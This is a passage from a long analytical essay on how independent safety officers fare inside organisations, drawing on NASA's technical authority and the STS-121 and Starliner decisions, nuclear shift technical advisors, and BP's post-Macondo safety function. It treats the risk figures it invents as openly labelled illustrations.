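The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office under an associate administrator, who would report directly to the head of NASA and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA set up the office in July 1986. But its chief never got that authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), and safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the programmes. In 1990 Congress's auditors called for central funding, which NASA had still not introduced when Columbia was lost in 2003.

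By the time Columbia was lost in 2003, shuttle managers decided how much safety work to buy from each centre. The programme manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had a safety staff of one. At Johnson, a single division chief represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at critical points. He also organised the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was assessing his own work. Careers in safety had lost prestige. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's analysis or try to win an argument in committee against people who almost always had more information and more analysts.

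A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank hit Columbia's wing 82 seconds after liftoff. The shuttle was in orbit for about two weeks, and some engineers wanted pictures of the damage. Before anyone had finished analysing the strike, programme managers decided that pictures were unnecessary. Safety representatives attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam, but the accident investigation board found them passive. When a colleague asked the most senior safety official at headquarters about getting pictures, the official deferred to the programme's managers.

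That official was Bryan O'Connor, a former test pilot who had commanded a shuttle mission and directed the shuttle programme. His experience made him highly credible, and he held one of the most senior safety posts in the agency, but he did not challenge the managers' view. He may have found it reasonable given what he had heard, and the arrangements around him gave him little reason to challenge it. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that the agency did not work this way.

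### The technical authority

The board looked for a better model in three organisations: Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's reactors; the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to prevent submarines from flooding; and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks Air Force rockets before launch. In all three, the people who set technical requirements and grant exceptions are separate from the managers who worry about cost and schedule. The head of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years. If nobody there offers a minority opinion, its leaders expect management to examine the matter critically itself.

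The Navy had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation, against 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the board picked organisations already known for success, and military and commercial launches differ in many ways besides who checks them.

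The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's specifications, requirements and any waivers, according to Spaceflight Now's summary. It also wanted a separate safety organisation to oversee safety at every level. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board predicted in its *Report Volume I* that people inside NASA would resist the changes.

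NASA took several attempts to settle on its version of the technical authority. In *Some Safety Lessons Learned*, O'Connor says this was because NASA had asked outside experts to judge its reforms against the board's "intent", but the experts, the board members they consulted and NASA's own leaders could not agree on what that intent was. Under the resulting arrangement, programme managers answer to their own chain of command on cost, schedule and performance, but need approval from the technical authority's officers for any exception to a technical requirement.

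NASA's programme-management rules describe how the arrangement works:

- **Appointment.** The administrator delegates technical authority to the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance and the chief health and medical officer. It passes from them to officers at the field centres and on individual programmes. The field centres and headquarters, rather than the programme manager, choose these officers.
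- **Pay.** The money for them comes from outside the programme's budget, which removes the dependence that the auditors criticised in 1990.
- **Appeal.** If an officer and a manager can't agree, they write down the agreed facts, both positions and their recommendations, and send the dispute to the next level of both chains. It can go up level by level to the administrator, who heads both. The manager may go ahead in the meantime, but has to inform the next level.
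- **Consent.** When a decision puts lives at risk, the people who would bear the risk, such as the astronauts, must agree to it as well.

In 2003 NASA also founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a group of specialists who run their own tests and analyses of difficult technical problems. Programmes don't control its budget, and anyone at NASA can ask it to investigate a problem. An officer who doubts a programme's analysis can therefore get another one, which deals with the mismatch in committee meetings that the board described. A safety organisation needs something like this to meet Woods's requirement that it be informed as well as independent.

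### Two no-go votes and a launch

In June 2006 NASA was preparing Discovery for mission STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia. On the first, a one-pound chunk of foam had come off a large ramp on the fuel tank. Engineers removed that type of ramp, and the most worrying remaining source of foam was a set of 37 smaller ramps called ice-frost ramps. The heaviest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, reports that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds were possible according to computer models, and that these could cause catastrophic damage if they hit the worst place at the worst time. A redesigned ramp had performed badly in wind tunnel tests, so senior managers kept the old design for the next few flights.

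Engineers rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", a category NASA treated as an unacceptable risk. No shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, said the risk was too great for him to accept alone and referred the decision to the agency's leaders.

O'Connor, still head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted "no-go" at the two-day flight readiness review. They had already opposed shipping the tank to Florida with the old ramps, according to Spaceflight Now. A propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres also called the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). The remaining members of the review board voted to fly, and Michael Griffin, the administrator, agreed.

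Griffin gave his reasons the same day, in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006):

- The ice-frost ramps had not caused the loss of a shuttle in 114 flights, so he doubted that "probable" was the right word.
- NASA planned only a few flights with the old ramps, and a hurried redesign might be worse.
- If foam damaged Discovery, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. Foam therefore threatened the vehicle and the shuttle programme, but not the crew.
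- The shuttle would retire in 2010 with about 16 flights still to make. Waiting now could mean rushing later.

Griffin's point about the 114 flights is weaker evidence against the engineers' "probable" rating than it seems. If "probable" means an even chance of losing a shuttle to this foam over 100 flights, the risk on any one flight is about 0.7%, and there is a 45% chance of flying 114 times without such a loss. The clean record would therefore not be surprising even if the rating was right. But on the same assumption, the risk is only about 2% over three flights, compared with about 10% over 16. Griffin could therefore argue for flying a few times while engineers worked on a better ramp without disputing the rating.

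Hale said the station could support a stranded crew for about 82 days and that the shuttle Atlantis could launch to rescue them about six weeks after the call. O'Connor accepted that the crew could probably get home, but admitted that sending Atlantis up with the same ramps would be a difficult decision.

Scolese and O'Connor both crossed out the printed statement of concurrence on the flight readiness certificate and wrote that they objected but would not appeal. Harwood's (2006) *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* reports that Scolese remained no-go because NASA might lose the vehicle, but would not appeal because the crew could shelter on the station. O'Connor gave the same objection and wrote that he would not contest Griffin's acceptance of the risk. An appeal would also have gone to Griffin, who had sat through the review and already decided. O'Connor told reporters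 that he saw no need to "throw my badge down" over a risk he considered only just unacceptable. He had voted no-go partly to make sure the decision reached Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

This counts as heeded advice because Griffin heard the objections and publicly explained why he disagreed, and the two dissenters recorded their positions in their own words. O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said in a joint statement, *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, that NASA was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open". Their votes also helped bring the decision to someone with the authority to risk an orbiter, which the safety staff did not manage to do during Columbia's flight.

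Several facts make this less impressive. Managers had overruled the same two men on the ramps earlier that year, and reversing that decision in June would have meant grounding a shuttle that was almost ready to launch. Griffin also made clear that he regarded what safety and engineering told him as advice, saying, "Advisors advise." The board had wanted a technical authority with complete control over waivers. NASA's version could stop a programme manager but not the administrator, who was under pressure to finish the space station by 2010.

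Discovery flew in July and landed safely, but this proves little because the disputed risk was probably below 1%. Comparing O'Connor's actions in 2003 and 2006 is more useful. He had the same job and much the same experience, but in 2003 he deferred in an informal conversation, while in 2006 he had to sign a certificate, had two days of analysis to draw on and voted against the launch. The new arrangements may explain the change, but NASA had also recently lost a crew to foam, and Griffin was asking people to speak up. Hale could remember only one earlier no-go recommendation at a flight readiness review.

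### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on a test flight planned to last eight days. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew docked after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing over whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule. NASA brought Starliner back empty in September, and the astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

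An independent team interviewed 66 people about the Starliner flight, and NASA published the team's 312-page report in February 2026. According to an extract in Roberto (2026), *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, the technical authorities and other groups outside the programme felt that managers undervalued or ignored their input, and it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision on the crew's return. Programme leaders seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone, and one interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother?"

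The Space Review's *We failed them* reports more from the interviews, in which people described shouting in meetings. Some thought they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The investigators also criticised NASA for accepting the risk of thruster trouble before the launch without resolving known doubts about overheating. They traced this tolerance of risk partly to the programme's aim of having two companies able to carry crews.

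Experience in shuttle operations may have made things worse. Some interviewees pointed out that three of the leading managers had worked there, when a damaged vehicle was often the crew's only way home. They suspected that these managers saw accepting the risk as the only realistic option, although this time the astronauts had a safe place to wait and another way back. The interviewees were speculating about their colleagues' motives, but people who have done the operators' work well can bring its old assumptions with them, and a safety officer could do the same.

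No one in these accounts describes being punished for dissent. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that has advised NASA and Congress since the Apollo 1 fire, called open retaliation for raising a safety concern "exceedingly unlikely" in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and said it had neither seen nor heard of any. The panel was more concerned about subtler discouragement, such as dismissive or disrespectful responses. The Starliner interviews fit that concern. Protecting an officer's pay and job removes the fear of speaking up, but it does little for someone who thinks the decision has already been made.

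The panel's next report focused on how NASA had classified the incident. NASA did not declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while Starliner was in orbit. The panel found that this left staff at both NASA and Boeing confused about who had the authority to decide and who was responsible for the risk, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. A declaration would also have triggered an investigation independent of the teams involved, as *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* explains. The panel wants NASA's rules to require a prompt declaration whenever an anomaly affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

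### Structure and culture

One reading of this history is that NASA repaired its structure but not its culture. Jared Isaacman, the administrator who released the Starliner report, came close to saying this when he called the failures of decision-making and leadership more troubling than those of the hardware.

After the loss of Challenger, NASA created a safety office but left the money and much of the authority with the programmes, so the loss of Columbia can't show that a sound structure fails in a bad culture. Evidence about culture is also less reliable than evidence about structure. Anyone can check who pays for a safety office, but investigators usually diagnose a bad culture after an accident, from interviews with people who already know the outcome. O'Connor complained that the Columbia board published volumes of technical evidence but nothing comparable to support its findings on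 organisation and culture.

The Starliner case is a better test, because by 2024 the technical authorities had their own funding and a formal route of appeal. Managers still made them feel ignored, but they got the extra analysis, and the astronauts did not return in a capsule that many engineers distrusted. That caution had some value, because a thruster in the crew module failed on the way down, leaving only one to control movement about one axis. According to the report, a crew on board would have died if the remaining thruster had also failed. Michigan Public (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that the mission was "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety".

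So the formal arrangements seem to have worked despite poor relations, at least when someone senior stepped in. NASA also had an easy alternative, since a SpaceX capsule could bring the astronauts home. Because a stranded crew could wait on the space station, it was easier for Griffin to overrule his advisers in 2006 and for NASA to follow the cautious advice in 2024. It is unclear how NASA would have decided if there had been no other way home.

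NASA also hadn't fully repaired the structure. It had designed the technical authority for spacecraft it controlled, but Starliner belonged to Boeing, and NASA's hands-off approach in the programme's early years left the agency short of data about the vehicle. Even with a secure job and the right to approve or refuse, a safety officer can't do much about a risk that nobody has measured. In February 2026, NASA's summary of the panel's latest report listed technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges, alongside its workforce, its budgets and the way it buys spacecraft.

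## Engineers placed on shift in nuclear control rooms

NASA's safety chief voted against the 2006 shuttle launch after two days of review. An adviser in a nuclear control room may have only a few minutes, while alarms sound and the crew is already working through an emergency procedure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created a post for such a person after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor for more than two hours. The operators believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Human error was a major contributor to the accident, according to the NRC's *Issue 134*. The NRC began to scrutinise control room staff, and operators' academic qualifications became one of its main concerns.

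The crew knew how to run the plant in normal conditions, but they lacked someone with the skill and the time to work out from confusing readings what the water and steam in the reactor were doing. In October 1979 the NRC wrote to every operating plant about a new post, the shift technical advisor. The advisor needed a bachelor's degree or an acceptable alternative, and special training in analysing and diagnosing accidents, according to *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984), from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The advisor did not need the senior operator's licence that the shift supervisor held.

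The supervisor stayed in command. The advisor's job was to evaluate unusual events, assess accidents as they developed and recommend what to do.

### Advisors whom nobody consulted

By April 1981 the NRC was unhappy with how plants were using shift technical advisors. The NRC's *The Role of Shift Technical Advisors and Importance of Reporting Operational Events* (1981) said that crews did not routinely ask for advice when they found a potential safety problem, and seemed to call on the advisor only when something was badly wrong. In many cases the plant's procedures did not properly define the advisor's duties. The NRC believed these problems were fairly widespread, but it gave no count.

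Four years later, an emergency at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio tested the arrangement. At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of the two main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, which keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later, but more equipment failed, an operator pressed the wrong two buttons, and within about seven minutes the plant had lost all feedwater.

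According to the NRC's official investigation, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), the advisor was on a 24-hour shift that night and was asleep in a room about half a mile from the plant when the control room phoned. He ran to his car. He had become an advisor in January, and this was his first reactor shutdown in the job. He was supposed to arrive within ten minutes of the call but reached the control room about 15 minutes after the shutdown, just as the crew were getting the first replacement pump to work.

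None of the operators asked him for technical advice. He looked things up for the shift supervisor in the emergency plan and, once the plant was stable, phoned the NRC. Because he had missed most of the event, he did not mention in his first call that the steam generators had almost emptied or that the plant had had no source of feedwater for nearly 12 minutes.

The investigators concluded that the advisor's help was neither available nor required, though whether it was required is debatable. Once both steam generators were dry, the emergency procedure required the crew to cool the reactor directly by pumping water through it and releasing the hot water into the containment building. The generators met the procedure's definition of dry at about 1:49. The supervisor held off, partly because he expected the feedwater back at any moment and partly because direct cooling would contaminate the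 building and shut the plant for days. He was under production pressure, and an independent advisor might have helped by watching for the point at which the procedure required direct cooling.

But an advisor in the room might not have changed much. The crew didn't know the generators were dry, because the computer display that would have shown the trend was out of order and the available gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches when the critical level was 8 inches. One of the operators also recommended direct cooling to the supervisor twice, and the operations superintendent told him by phone to prepare for it if an auxiliary pump wasn't working within a minute. An advisor five months into the job would probably not have had more influence than two people the supervisor already knew.

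The operators' experience with the equipment saved the plant. The assistant shift supervisor left the control room and got a spare pump ready in about four minutes, a task that had taken other operators 15 to 20 minutes in walk-throughs. Two equipment operators couldn't start the auxiliary pumps until a more experienced colleague arrived and opened the valves with a wrench. An engineering degree would have been little use for either job. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the crew acted on a wrong diagnosis for hours, so an analyst would have had much more time to help.

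The NRC then considered whether to require advisors to be in or near the control room. It dropped the question after a 1986 survey found only three plants without an advisor on shift, according to the NRC's *Issue 125*.

### Giving the job to a senior operator

Well before Davis-Besse, the NRC was planning to let plants combine the advisor's and senior operator's posts. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had supported the idea since 1982, although it acknowledged when advising the NRC on an earlier version that this moved away from having an advisor independent of the operations staff. The committee hoped that higher qualifications would bring better pay and status, and so attract better people to control rooms.

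One member, Jesse Ebersole, disagreed in a comment attached to the committee's 1984 letter. He thought some of the "new, green" advisors had given the separate post a bad name, and admitted that a few might do more harm than good in a control room, but he still wanted someone there with a different perspective. He cited the Air Florida jet that hit Washington's 14th Street bridge in 1982. It had two pilots and no flight engineer, and Ebersole believed a third person's view would have prevented the crash.

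David Ward, the acting chairman, thought instead that shift supervisors should eventually have engineering degrees themselves, so that the same person had both analytical ability and authority. He thought a separate engineer would be a "back-seat driver" in an emergency, and suggested that an engineering group on call at the site could provide deeper technical help. The weakness of this suggestion became clear ten months later at Davis-Besse, when the advisor on call missed nearly all of the emergency.

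When NRC staff checked Ebersole's example, the investigator in charge of the Air Florida case told them that a third crew member would not have prevented the accident. A presidential task force had also found in 1981 that safety did not justify adding one to new airliners. These findings weakened Ebersole's example more than his argument, since a control room crew has to diagnose a far wider range of faults than a cockpit crew, sometimes over several hours. His complaint that advisors were inexperienced did not justify merging the posts either, because plants could have hired more experienced engineers.

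The NRC (1984) accepted that a senior operator who also served as the advisor would find it harder to keep a "diverse" perspective. It was willing to give up some independence to get someone who combined engineering training with operating experience and whose advice the crew would accept more readily.

The commissioners approved the policy in September 1985. Under the option they preferred, a plant could drop the separate post if one of the licensed senior operators it already needed on each shift also served as the advisor. That operator needed a degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science, or a professional engineer's licence. Under the other option, the plant kept a separate advisor, who was supposed to take an active part in the shift's work. In February 1986 the NRC asked plants for their plans.

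Plants could give the dual role to the assistant shift supervisor or, in the version the committee reviewed in 1984, to the shift supervisor, who would then both give and receive the advice. The supervisor might understand the reactor better than before, but nobody else on the shift would have the job of questioning the supervisor's diagnosis.

### What plants chose

Most plants did not take the NRC's preferred option. *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader* (Partlow, 1992) reports that 32 reactors relied entirely on dual-role staff and 79 had separate advisors when NRC staff surveyed them in May 1991. One likely reason is that the dual role required a licensed senior operator with a suitable degree on every shift, and many plants may not have had enough of them.

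Many of the separate advisors had little to do with the crew:

- At 15 of the 79 reactors, their duties did not include much involvement in the shift's activities.
- At 20, they were on call and spent much of their time outside the control room. Some worked 24-hour duties and had somewhere to sleep at the plant, as at Davis-Besse.
- At many plants, they trained separately from the crew they would have to advise in an emergency.

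The figure of 20 is surprising because the 1986 survey found only three plants without advisors on shift. The two surveys may have used slightly different counting methods, but the NRC also found that some plants had never made the changes they promised in 1986.

At several plants with separate advisors, the staff seemed to lack confidence in them. Crews may have thought the advisors weren't able enough, but they also had few chances to see what the advisors could do. An engineer who waits in another building has to earn the crew's respect during an accident. Engineers can earn it earlier by reading the logs, attending the shift handover and practising emergencies with the crew.

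Dual-role staff had different problems. When a senior operator became the advisor in an emergency, the crew could be left short of people to direct the response, read out procedures and work the controls. It was also hard to help command the crew while standing back to assess the "big picture". NRC staff expected crews to find a dual-role advisor more credible, because that person knew the plant and trained with them, but did not measure whether crews took more of the advice.

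Some plants had their advisors report to managers outside operations. NRC staff thought this might make the advisors more objective, but warned that it had to be balanced against the need for the crew to accept the advisors. Woods saw safety organisations in general as facing the same conflict between independence and involvement.

### Spare hands in an emergency

Plants also gave advisors other jobs, which could take them away from the control room when the crew most needed advice. In June 1991, lightning struck the switchyard at the Yankee-Rowe plant in Massachusetts, starting a fire and cutting off outside power and normal telephone service. The shift was short-staffed, and once the plant was initially stable, the supervisor sent the advisor to another part of the site to phone the plant manager. The Davis-Besse advisor had also ended up making phone calls.

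Vermont Yankee went further and had its advisor lead the fire brigade. The company said this was the best use of the advisor's knowledge. After about 18 months of meetings and letters, NRC staff concluded that the two jobs were incompatible, because a fire could cause the accident that the advisor was there to assess. They still let the plant keep the arrangement while they reviewed the policy for all plants.

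That review led to no new requirements, and the NRC closed the matter in 1996, according to its *Issue 175*. In 1993 the NRC had warned plants that jobs such as fire brigade leader or communicator could distract advisors from assessing an accident. It had also commissioned a study of staffing at seven plants, which found that they had no systematic way of deciding how many people a shift needed and were trying to cut operating costs. *Issue 175*, last updated in November 2025, mentions no later change, so plants apparently still have the choice they were given in 1985.

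The part-time safety officers in the National Guard were in a similar position, since flying took up nearly all their time. In a control room the conflict is more sudden, because the advisor may have plenty of time to advise on an ordinary night but none in an emergency, when a short-staffed supervisor will naturally use whoever seems free.

### An outsider or a senior member of the crew

In the squadrons and at NASA, it is hard to separate the effect of who the safety officer was from the effect of the post's powers. The shift technical advisor allows a somewhat cleaner comparison, because the NRC let plants give the same duty, advising the supervisor in an emergency, to either an engineer from outside the crew or a senior operator within it. The role carried no veto in either case. But a senior operator who served as advisor also had a licence and a place in the chain of command, so if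 crews listened more to these dual-role staff, the reason could be their experience or their rank.

An invented example shows what one would need to know to choose between them. Suppose the crew has misdiagnosed a fault. An advisor can help only by being in the room in time, noticing the mistake and persuading the crew to act. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives the share of mistakes that the advisor corrects:

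| | In the room in time | Notices the mistake | Crew acts on the advice | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate advisor, on call | 80% | 60% | 50% | 24% |
| Separate advisor, on shift | 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Dual-role senior operator | 100% | 35% | 80% | 28% |

On these figures the senior operator is better than an engineer on call but slightly worse than one who stays with the crew. Small changes to the numbers would reverse the order. For instance, training the separate advisor with the crew might raise the 50%, and giving the senior operator fewer other tasks might raise the 35%.

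The NRC's reviews show how many reactors kept advisors on call, but not how often advisors spotted a mistake or how often crews took their advice. They also do not compare how the 32 reactors with dual-role staff and the 79 with separate advisors performed in emergencies. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the plants chose their own arrangements, and those with enough graduate senior operators to fill the dual role may have been better run in other ways.

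The studies of individual events were also brief, with teams usually spending one to three days at a plant to interview staff and collect records. The NRC drew its general conclusions from 17 such studies. These covered events serious enough to attract attention, so if an advisor corrected a misreading and nothing further went wrong, there would probably have been no event to study.

The case against keeping an outside engineer at a distance is fairly strong, because the same complaint appears in the 1981 circular, the Davis-Besse investigation and the 1991 survey. There is much less evidence that merging the posts works better. The NRC had good reasons to expect crews to trust a senior operator, but its own studies found that such a person struggled to stand back from the crew's work. An executive who both leads research and serves as safety officer, as has happened at Anthropic, could have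 the same difficulty.

Plants could test this in the simulators where they already train and examine crews. They could give the same misleading fault to similar crews, some with a separate advisor and others with a dual-role one, and record who noticed the mistake, how soon they spoke up and whether the supervisor changed course.

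## Safety specialists in oil, gas and other industrial companies

A large oil company has safety officers at its refineries and offshore platforms, and more senior ones at head office. The local officers know the plant, but they often work for the manager whose output would fall if their advice were followed. Head-office experts can object more freely but may never hear about the decision. BP had two disasters in about five years with a structure like this, and then changed who its safety staff reported to.

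### Refineries run as separate businesses

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP formed and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) examined process safety at the company's five US refineries. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and dangerous leaks, while personal safety deals with accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one person.

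The panel found that BP had no high-ranking leader dedicated to process safety in its refining business, Izundu reported for the Oil & Gas Journal. According to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership*, refinery managers had wide discretion, and BP had not clearly defined what it expected of them on process safety or shown that it effectively held them or their superiors accountable for the results. A safety officer who disagreed with a refinery manager therefore had no obvious senior ally, and the manager had little to fear from ignoring the advice. The panel could not establish whether cost-cutting was to blame.

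According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, BP treated its sites as "freestanding commercial organisations", and its limited oversight focused on whether they met their cost-cutting targets. Head office was therefore likely to question a manager about overspending but might not notice if safety work was put off to save money.

A few months before the explosion, BP had also run workshops that taught its workers to recognise weak signals of danger. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who studied the accident, writes in *The use and abuse of culture* (2018) that people became good at spotting the signals and reported them, but BP had set aside no resources for dealing with the reports and did nothing about them. The workers soon became disillusioned. This is a good example of why Woods wanted safety organisations to control substantial resources of their own.

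After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. Soon after Tony Hayward became chief executive in 2007, however, BP's Alaskan subsidiary seems to have moved its health, safety and environment team to a lower tier of management and ended the team's direct line to the subsidiary's president. This comes from ProPublica's *The Questions BP Didn't Answer* (2010), so BP's reasons are unknown.

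On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion and fire on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and injured 17. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists corporate governance and safety culture among the key issues. *How BP Commission Dropped Ball*, a Belfer Center opinion article, argues that the commission that investigated the spill should have examined governance and safety culture across the whole company.

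*How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, summarises a fuller account of the engineers' position that Hopkins gave in a 2012 book. BP was then among the most decentralised of the big oil companies. Engineers who proposed a safer method took it to their local manager, who immediately weighed it against production and cost. No senior engineer assessed the technical case first, so a good proposal could be rejected at the lowest level. BP had also reduced its head-office staff, and the remaining experts wrote guidelines but did not check how sites applied them.

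### A safety division with powers to intervene

In September 2010 Bob Dudley, BP's incoming chief executive, announced a new Safety and Operational Risk function. It would have authority to intervene in all aspects of BP's technical activities and would place its own experts in refineries, exploration projects and other operating units (EHS Today, *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division*, 2010). Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to Dudley (SHP, *BP launches new safety unit*, 2010). By June 2011 the function was fully operational, and Bly told staff it was "at the heart" of BP's efforts to regain public trust (PropertyCasualty360, 2011).

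In many companies, the local safety officer has a solid line on the organisation chart to the site manager, who usually appoints and appraises them, and a dotted line, which marks a weaker connection, to head office. BP reversed this arrangement. Its safety specialists worked at the site and served the site manager, but they reported to the separate safety function. A rig manager who disliked an objection could no longer punish the specialist through their appraisal, and the specialist could take the dispute up a chain that ended with the chief executive.

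This arrangement resembles NASA's technical authority. It was meant to make safety staff both independent and involved, two of Woods's requirements that tend to conflict. It is less clear how much the specialists could stop. According to BP's annual report, quoted by Monteiro and colleagues, they had "defined intervention rights", which could mean a right to approve certain steps or only a right to refer a disagreement upwards. The safety function also had to make sure that operations followed common standards and then audit whether they had. Unless different people did these two jobs, the function would be checking its own work, as the safety chief at NASA's Johnson Space Center did before the loss of Columbia.

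In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, written about four years after the blowout, Hopkins judged the reorganisation a success. Before it, BP's safety experts had very little power and answered to commercial managers. Afterwards the "voices of safety" were "powerful and heard loud and clear in the boardroom". But Hopkins gave no examples of decisions that the new function had changed, and he warned in the same article that companies are often very good in the years after an accident. It is unclear whether the function kept its influence as managers' memories of the blowout faded.

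BP's later accident record would not settle the matter either, because any improvement could have had causes other than the new safety posts. When BP created the safety function, it also split its exploration and production business into three functional divisions, according to Process Engineering's *New BP boss moves to tackle disaster-prone performance* (2010). Its managers had also just lived through a catastrophe, and fear of another blowout could have made them more careful.

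### Hopkins's hypothesis

Monteiro and colleagues examine the hypothesis, drawn from Hopkins's conclusion about BP, that a decentralised safety structure undermines operational safety, by which they mean preventing and controlling major accidents. They call a structure decentralised when each site or business unit makes its own safety decisions and head-office experts give advice when asked. The remedy is a direct reporting line from local safety officers to a senior central head who is not responsible for production, along with authority to intervene.

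The reasoning is that rewards can influence a safety officer's judgement. The manager on the solid reporting line appraises the officer, as a squadron commander does, and this can affect the officer's pay. People also want their boss's approval and want to feel that they are making a valuable contribution. When a safety officer has to decide whether a risk is tolerable, nobody in the unit wants the answer to be no, so the officer may call the risk moderate without consciously giving in to anyone. After enough of these judgements, a practice that began as an exception becomes normal.

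Hopkins extends this argument to culture in the 2018 talk, using the example of a railway in New South Wales whose obsession with punctuality contributed to a crash at Glenbrook, where the driver was speeding to make up time. Supervisors interrogated drivers who arrived late, and in extreme cases the railway fined them or suspended them for the day. Top managers received punctuality figures twice a day. Hopkins argues that this monitoring and punishment created the culture, and that a company that wants safe practices needs to put similar effort into measuring and rewarding them. On this view, people who blame NASA's culture rather than its structure overlook how the structure produced the culture.

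Monteiro and colleagues find a similar pattern at Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The company left nuclear safety to its plant department, so severe accidents never appeared on the list of risks its central risk managers discussed. After the 2011 disaster, it created a safety unit that reported directly to the board.

Leaving decisions with the sites has advantages. Local staff know their own equipment, and senior managers who must approve everything become overloaded and slow. A central expert may also miss a decision that the site must make that afternoon. In a companion paper, Monteiro and colleagues propose a design meant to make safety more central and independent while keeping the ability to find and fix problems locally. The safety officer can therefore still work at the site under the hypothesis, which concerns who controls the officer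 and can overrule the site.

### Evidence from one oil company

Monteiro and colleagues studied the exploration and production arm of an unnamed oil and gas company. In 2016 and 2017 they observed meetings, interviewed staff and read documents. Each operating unit had its own safety manager, who worked for the unit's general manager and had a secondary reporting line to head office. The company reversed this arrangement for human resources, which it had reorganised at around the same time, so that each unit's personnel manager answered to head office. Evidently the company could centralise a function when it wanted uniform practice and lower costs.

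If an expert in one central department objected to an operating unit's plan, the unit's staff asked an expert in another. The experts began meeting informally to find out whether they had been asked the same question and to avoid giving conflicting answers. Only one person in the corporate safety department did technical work on process safety, and the researchers call that person's workload impossible.

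Two production facilities in different units responded in opposite ways when a pump in a safety system was out of service for repair, leaving no spare. The first facility had two pumps and needed one. Its staff treated the loss of the spare as a change that required a risk analysis, and obtained an expensive temporary system as a backup. At the second facility, which had three pumps and needed two, staff filled in the forms, decided that nothing had changed because two pumps still worked, and carried on for almost two months with no extra protection. The regulator noticed the difference during inspections and shut the second facility down.

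The researchers did not calculate which facility was in more danger, but an illustration is easy. Suppose each pump has a 5% chance of failing when needed, independently of the others. The chance that the whole system fails is then:

| | All pumps available | One pump under repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, one needed | 0.25% | 5% |
| Three pumps, two needed | 0.7% | 9.8% |

On these assumptions, the facility that took no precautions had about twice the risk of the one that took them. Its staff had asked whether the system could still work instead of how much more likely it was to fail. A competent engineer from outside the unit would probably have spotted the mistake, but the unit didn't have to consult one.

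In another unit, the company's engineers had tightened a standard for work on onshore wells. Crews now always had to separate gas from the fluid coming out of the well and burn the gas with a flare. The unit's contract provided only a limited number of flares. Rather than change the contract, the unit's managers asked a local team to assess the risk of releasing the gas unburned. The team recommended portable gas detectors, and the unit approved a waiver. It had approved three similar waivers within two months. Nobody consulted the engineers who had written the standard. On the day of the accident, nobody monitored the gas. Two hours after work began, a cloud of gas caught fire and severely injured two operators.

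The third case ended better. Two senior executives, worried about maintenance on offshore facilities, asked head office to look for bad practices. A corporate safety expert found that crews were removing and replacing bolts on pressurised pipe joints under a procedure that omitted important requirements of the industry standard. The expert recommended stopping at once. This would disrupt maintenance already under way, so the dispute went up to the two executives, who stopped the work despite the high cost.

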